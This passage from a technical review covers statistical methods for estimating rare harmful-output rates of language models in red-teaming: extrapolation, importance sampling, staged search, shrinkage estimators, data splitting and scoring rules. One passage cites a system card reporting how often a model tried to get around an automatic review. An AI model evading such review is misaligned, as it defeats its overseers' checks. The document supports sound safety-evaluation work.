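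Reichherzer and colleagues estimate both the failure rate and the slope of the line from a single batch of 1,024 labelled responses, using the token probabilities of the failures in it. They checked 41 rate estimates against directly measured rates, some below 0.01%, and 37 were within a factor of three. The method also needs many unlabelled responses to decide where to take the batch, so it reduces judging more than text generation. All the tests involved one family of models and flaws in short pieces of code.

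Reichherzer and colleagues also found cases in which importance sampling failed badly. For one programming task with a failure rate of 0.012%, its estimate was about 1% of the true value, while extrapolation was 31% too high. The altered model had rarely written the kinds of faulty program that the original wrote, so the batch contained almost nothing relevant to reweight. Nobody could have detected this error from the batch without the direct measurements. Extrapolation also failed in some cases, with one estimate five times too high and another eight times too low.

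Most outside testers can only send prompts and read responses. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate rare behaviour under this limit by searching in stages. They generate artificial prompts at random, keep those with the most extreme responses, and look for similar prompts with even more extreme ones. If each of three stages keeps the top tenth, the last group represents 0.1% of the original prompts. They tested this on very long and very repetitive responses from 12 models, with as few as 200 responses per estimate. The rates apply to the artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues say they are not estimates for real use. The search also needs a graded score, which a simple "harmful" or "harmless" label doesn't provide.

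| Method | Access needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues; Yang and colleagues) | Model weights | The altered model produces the same kinds of failure as the original |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Ability to continue unfinished responses; internal data improve it | Unfinished responses give early signs of harm (otherwise the estimate is imprecise) |
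| Extrapolation (Pernice and Aranguri; Reichherzer and colleagues) | Token probabilities of the model and a relative that fails more often or less often | The logarithm of the failure rate stays on a straight line |
| Staged search (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompts and responses | Severity has degrees, and the artificial prompts are relevant |

The first three methods mostly estimate the rate for one prompt at a time. Since rewording a prompt can change its rate by several powers of ten, a tester would need to repeat the procedure for many prompts in each category. The tester could then learn more from pooling these estimates than from pooling the original zeros, because estimates ranging from one in a million to one in a hundred contain information about how the rates vary.

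### Zero out of how many?

A reported zero is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Reichherzer and colleagues cite the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model tried to get around an automatic review in 0.0% of samples. No events in 100 samples would give an upper limit on the rate of 3%, and none in 100,000 would give 0.003%. Kaur reviewed nine documents from AI developers and found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials.

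Even when the number of trials is known exactly, it may be in the wrong unit. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, which found harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many of those were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response. The unit would matter even if no responses had been harmful. Zero in 328 independent trials gives an upper limit of 0.91%, while zero in 1,640 gives 0.18%. The second limit is too low if the five responses to a prompt tend to be all harmful or all harmless.

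The difference is larger for testers who adapt their attacks. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the previous response, has run one trial rather than 100. If that campaign fails, the upper limit on its success rate is 95%, rather than the 3% that 100 independent trials would give.

A zero can also mean that the test never ran. *Silent Success* (2026) describes an automatic check on software releases that passed because it had examined nothing. It recommends reporting how many cases the check examined and adding a third verdict, "unable to determine", that blocks the release. In red-teaming, a crashed judge or a batch of empty responses could likewise produce a misleading zero. Running the whole test on a model known to fail would expose the fault, since a working test should record failures.

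## How can a tester find out which estimator is more accurate?

The most direct way is to test some categories so heavily that their true failure rates are nearly known, then see how well each estimator recovers those rates from a few attempts. Feng and colleagues tested SABER in a similar way, treating 10,000 attempts per request as the truth. A tester with 100 categories could proceed as follows:

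1. Choose 20 categories at random before seeing any results. Make 10,000 attempts in each of them, and 20 in each of the other 80.
2. Draw 20 attempts at random from each heavily tested category, and calculate its reference rate from the remaining 9,980.
3. Fit every estimator to the 100 small counts, then compare its estimates for the 20 categories with their reference rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times with new draws, and average the errors.

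The reference rate leaves out the 20 drawn attempts so that no hit counts on both sides of the comparison. The other 80 categories help fit the prior, because using only 20 categories would put the pooling methods at a disadvantage. A random choice of 20 has an 80% chance of missing the worst category, so the tester should also make many new attempts in the categories with the most hits and report the errors for those categories separately.

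Even heavy testing leaves some noise in the reference rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026) calculate in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the relative error of such a rate is about one over the square root of the expected number of hits. With 10,000 attempts and a true rate of 0.1%, the relative error is 32%. Their reference rates came from 4.3 billion inputs to very small language models, and at a probability of one in a billion the relative error was still 48%.

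### Splitting the attempts

This procedure takes about 200,000 attempts. An alternative that needs fewer is to fit each estimator to half of the attempts in every category and predict the other half. Data thinning, which Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, lets the tester do this even with only the totals. Chen and Lei apply it to binomial counts. To hold out m of a category's n attempts, a computer picks m at random and counts the hits among them. If the number of hits is binomial, the two parts are independent and have the same failure rate.

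The parts of a split dataset are not independent if several attempts reword the same attack. *Negative binomial count splitting for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (2023) describes a similar problem with gene counts. When the counts vary more than the assumed model allows, the parts are correlated and the validation fails. A red-teamer should therefore keep all the wordings of an attack on the same side of the split.

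The held-out proportion h is itself noisy, so its squared distance from an estimate δ overstates the error. Brown (2008), in *In-season prediction of batting averages*, subtracts an estimate of this noise. With very few held-out attempts, the unbiased version is

estimated squared error = (h − δ)² − h(1 − h)/(m − 1),

averaged over categories. The noise cancels when we subtract one estimator's error from another's, but not when we divide them. In the example with 100 categories, splitting the 20 attempts in half gives the beta-binomial about 0.34 times the error of the raw proportion. Without the correction, the ratio would appear to be 0.67.

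A split also shows which estimator is more accurate for a smaller test. The table shows the expected squared error relative to that of the raw proportion, assuming the prior fitted earlier by the method of moments is right.

| Attempts used for fitting | Raw proportion | Overall mean | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.04 | 0.51 |

With all 20 attempts, the overall mean is slightly less accurate than the raw proportion, but a half split would make it look almost twice as accurate. Chen and Lei hold out only a fifth of the data in two of their applications, which comes closer to the full test but leaves fewer attempts to check the predictions. Averaging over many random splits keeps the result from depending on any one split.

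### Which estimators to compare

Beating the raw proportion is a weak test when there are few attempts, since even the overall mean, which ignores each category's own count, may do so. Brown found this when he estimated the ability of 567 batters from the first half of the 2005 baseball season and checked the estimates against the second half. With the raw average's error set to 1, the overall mean had an error of 0.85, and a nonparametric empirical Bayes method had the lowest, at 0.51. Shrinkage with a normal prior had an error of 0.59 when he fitted the prior by moments, but 0.90 when he fitted it by maximum likelihood, which was worse than the overall mean. Brown attributes this partly to better batters having more times at bat, which violates the method's assumptions.

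Much of the gain came from accounting for pitchers, who bat far worse than other players. When Brown analysed the other players separately, their overall mean scored 0.38 and the best of the other methods scored 0.36. If types of harm clearly differ, a red-teamer should therefore include the average for each type among the estimators being compared.

The table gives the main competitors and their estimates for the example.

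| Estimator | 0 hits in 20 | 1 hit in 20 | 5 hits in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw proportion | 0% | 5% | 25% |
| Raw proportion with half a hit and half a miss added | 2.4% | 7.1% | 26.2% |
| Overall mean | 1.15% | 1.15% | 1.15% |
| Beta-binomial, by moments | 0.56% | 3.1% | 13.3% |
| Zero-inflated beta-binomial, half the categories at zero | 0.64% | 3.2% | 9.5% |
| Best-fitting prior of any shape | 0.71% | 2.0% | 22% |

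The last three estimates differ most for the worst category, by more than a factor of two. Comparing their accuracy therefore depends mostly on the few categories with many hits.

Drug-safety research gives some evidence on whether a flexible prior needs a separate group at zero. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2025), in *Flexible Empirical Bayesian Approaches to Pharmacovigilance*, simulated reports of 43 side effects for seven groups of drugs, with structural zeros at 0%, 25% or 50%. A prior made of two gamma distributions became less accurate as structural zeros increased, but adding a third component for those zeros prevented the decline. Two flexible priors without a dedicated zero group were the most accurate at every level. Some of their advantage came from a better estimate of how many reports to expect by chance, which the older methods didn't use. The study also measured error only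 for side effects that truly occurred more often than expected, so its results don't show how accurate the methods are for the rarest events.

### Scores for small rates

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) reviews proper scores, which have the best expected value when the forecast is the true probability. Squared error and the log score (the logarithm of the probability given to the observed outcome) are both proper, but they treat small rates very differently.

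Squared error gives little weight to large relative errors in low rates. If a category's true rate is 0.1% and the estimate is 0.01%, the squared error is 0.0009², or less than one in a million. An estimate of 9% for a category with a true rate of 10% has a squared error more than 120 times as large. Yet the tenfold underestimate implies a 10% chance of at least one hit in 1,000 attempts, when the true chance is 63%.

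The log score penalises such underestimates more heavily, and the penalty is infinite if a hit follows an estimate of zero. With a random half split of the example, about seven of the 100 categories would have no hits in the first half and at least one in the second, so the raw proportion would almost certainly get an infinite penalty. Some analysts avoid this by raising very small probabilities to a fixed minimum. *RCProb* (2026), which tests classifiers, uses a minimum of 10⁻¹⁵, which makes the penalty 34.5 for each hit that follows an estimate of zero. A minimum of one in a million would make it 13.8, so the raw proportion's score depends mainly on the arbitrary choice of minimum. A fairer competitor here is the proportion calculated after adding half a hit and half a miss to each category's counts.

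When several attempts are held out, the tester should score the probability that the full model gives to the held-out count. Using only the posterior mean would ignore uncertainty about the rate, as it did in forecasts of ASR@N.

No score can make up for too few hits. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that evaluating rare events can take large samples even with a suitable score. If the true rate is 0.1%, the expected advantage of a 0.1% estimate over a 0.01% estimate reaches twice its standard error after about 20,000 held-out attempts with squared error, and about 11,000 with the log score.

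Testers can also compute a log score by leaving out one observation at a time and predicting it from the rest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used this method to choose a model that partially pools five laboratory tasks over one that treats them separately. But a model that predicts well can still estimate rates inaccurately. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), which estimates the quality of a language model's answers, reports that a basic model sometimes had a better leave-one-out score than a more elaborate one and still missed the true quality.

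Interval coverage is the share of reference rates that fall inside an estimator's 95% intervals. The tester should also report the intervals' average width, because an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the true rate, and should calculate coverage separately for the categories with high rates. Without reference rates, the tester can only check intervals for the held-out counts. That check is uninformative when hits are rare, because predicting "no hits" for every category in the example would be right about 91% of the time after splitting the data in half.

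Recall of the worst categories is the share of the truly worst categories, say ten, that an estimator ranks among its own worst ten. If all categories have the same number of attempts and share a prior, the raw proportion and the beta-binomial rank them in the same order, so their recall is the same. Recall can't replace a measure of error. In Tan and colleagues' simulations, most methods found similar shares of the true side effects but differed considerably in how accurately they estimated the strength of those effects. The classification tests of DCMD have the same limitation.

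### A score with adjustable penalties

Parulekar and Liu designed a family of scores for estimates of very small probabilities. For a true rate q and an estimate p, the score is

q^(a−2−γ) · ∫ (t − q) · (t + ε)^(−a) dt, integrated from q to p,

and lower is better. (They write α for a, which here would be easy to confuse with the beta parameter.) The number a sets the relative penalties for estimates that are too low and too high. A positive γ gives more weight to rarer events, and the small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. With γ and ε at zero, the penalty for a tenfold error is the same at every true rate:

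| Value of a | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error, rescaled) | 0.4 | 40.5 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito loss) | 6.7 | 1.4 |

Parulekar and Liu used these scores to compare four estimators on language models with one, two and four layers. Each estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice, for tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The two best methods used the models' internal activations. One usually overestimated, while the other, Parulekar and Liu's own, was less biased but sometimes gave estimates that were far too low.

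Changing the score reversed the order of the two methods. At a = 1.5, the new method had average losses of 17, 51 and 28 on the three models, compared with 67, 54 and 47 for the older one. At a = 2, the older method had lower losses on all three, with 8 against 670 on the smallest. Two existing scores, squared error on a logarithmic scale and Itakura–Saito loss, showed the same reversal, so it isn't specific to the new family of scores. Unlike those two, the new scores can include estimates of exactly zero, which the two remaining methods often produced. Earlier work had first adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't know in practice.

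The new method's lead at a = 1.5 also weakened when Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the noisiest reference rates, and it no longer won on every model. None of the four methods pools counts across categories, so the experiment provides evidence about how to score estimators but does not test shrinkage.

The first factor in the score, q^(a−2−γ), leaves the true rate as the best answer when that rate is known, but changes the best answer when the rate is uncertain. If a clean category is equally likely to have a rate of 0.01% or 1%, the posterior mean is 0.505%. With γ = 0, the best-scoring estimate is 0.505% at a = 2 but 0.1% at a = 1.5. A tester who wants to know whether posterior means are accurate should therefore use a = 2 when γ = 0, because the factor then equals 1.

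The choice of ε also affects the loss for the raw proportion much more than the loss for the other estimators. At a = 1.5 and a true rate of 0.1%, an estimate of zero has a loss of 59 if ε is one in a million, and 196 if ε is one in ten million. Since most raw proportions in a sparse test are zero, the tester should fix ε in advance and report the results for several values.

### Checking the number of zeros

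A predictive check tests whether a fitted model could plausibly have produced the observed data. *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (2026) lists one for zeros, in which the tester simulates many datasets from the model and sees whether the observed number of zeros falls within the range the simulations usually produce. In the example, both the single shared rate and the beta-binomial pass, as the earlier comparison of observed and predicted zeros suggested.

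The largest count is a better check on the single rate, which can't explain the category with five hits. Leaving each category out of the fit before checking its count makes the test stricter, because the category can't influence its own prediction. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) studies such checks, including on binomial models fitted to beta-binomial data.

When several models pass, more attempts can distinguish them. Suppose the tester picks 20 of the clean categories at random and makes 1,000 new attempts in each. The beta-binomial fitted by moments predicts hits in about ten of them, the zero-inflated binomial fitted the same way predicts hits in one or two, and the distribution with rates of 0.8% and 15% predicts hits in all 20. These 20,000 attempts would rule out at least two of the three models. They would not distinguish the beta-binomial from a zero-inflated beta-binomial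 with half of all categories at zero, which predicts hits in about eight.

### Is the difference larger than the noise?

One estimator may appear more accurate only because of a few categories that happened to be in the test. To check, the tester calculates the difference between the two estimators' errors in each category, then draws 100 categories at random with replacement and averages their differences. Repeating the draw thousands of times shows how much the result depends on the choice of categories. The tester should resample whole categories, because resampling single attempts would not account for how much the categories differ. Ideally, the tester also refits the prior in each repetition.

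For the half split of the example, the raw proportion's mean squared error exceeds the beta-binomial's by 7.2 squared percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. The overall mean's error exceeds the beta-binomial's by 1.9, with a standard error of 2.5. These figures average over random splits and keep the prior fitted to all the data, which slightly favours the beta-binomial. From these counts, a tester can conclude that shrinkage is more accurate than the raw proportion with ten attempts per category, but not that it is more accurate than giving every category the same rate. The category with five hits accounts for the beta-binomial's whole advantage over the overall mean. It is missing from 37% of the resampled sets, and in most of those the overall mean has the lower error.

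Brown reached a similar conclusion with far more data. In simulations based on the 486 batters who weren't pitchers, the differences between the overall mean and the shrinkage methods varied so much that he doubted their ranking would hold in another season. Only the raw average was clearly worse than the rest.

Chen and Lei resample units to decide whether a change from raw proportions is worthwhile. In data on 9,821 job openings, with four applications per opening from each of two racial groups, their fitted estimator gave the raw rates no weight, and they couldn't rule out that the overall mean was best. For the share of inventors among students at 423 colleges, which averaged 0.56%, the raw rates got 98% of the weight. Even there, the resampling favoured a little shrinkage over none.
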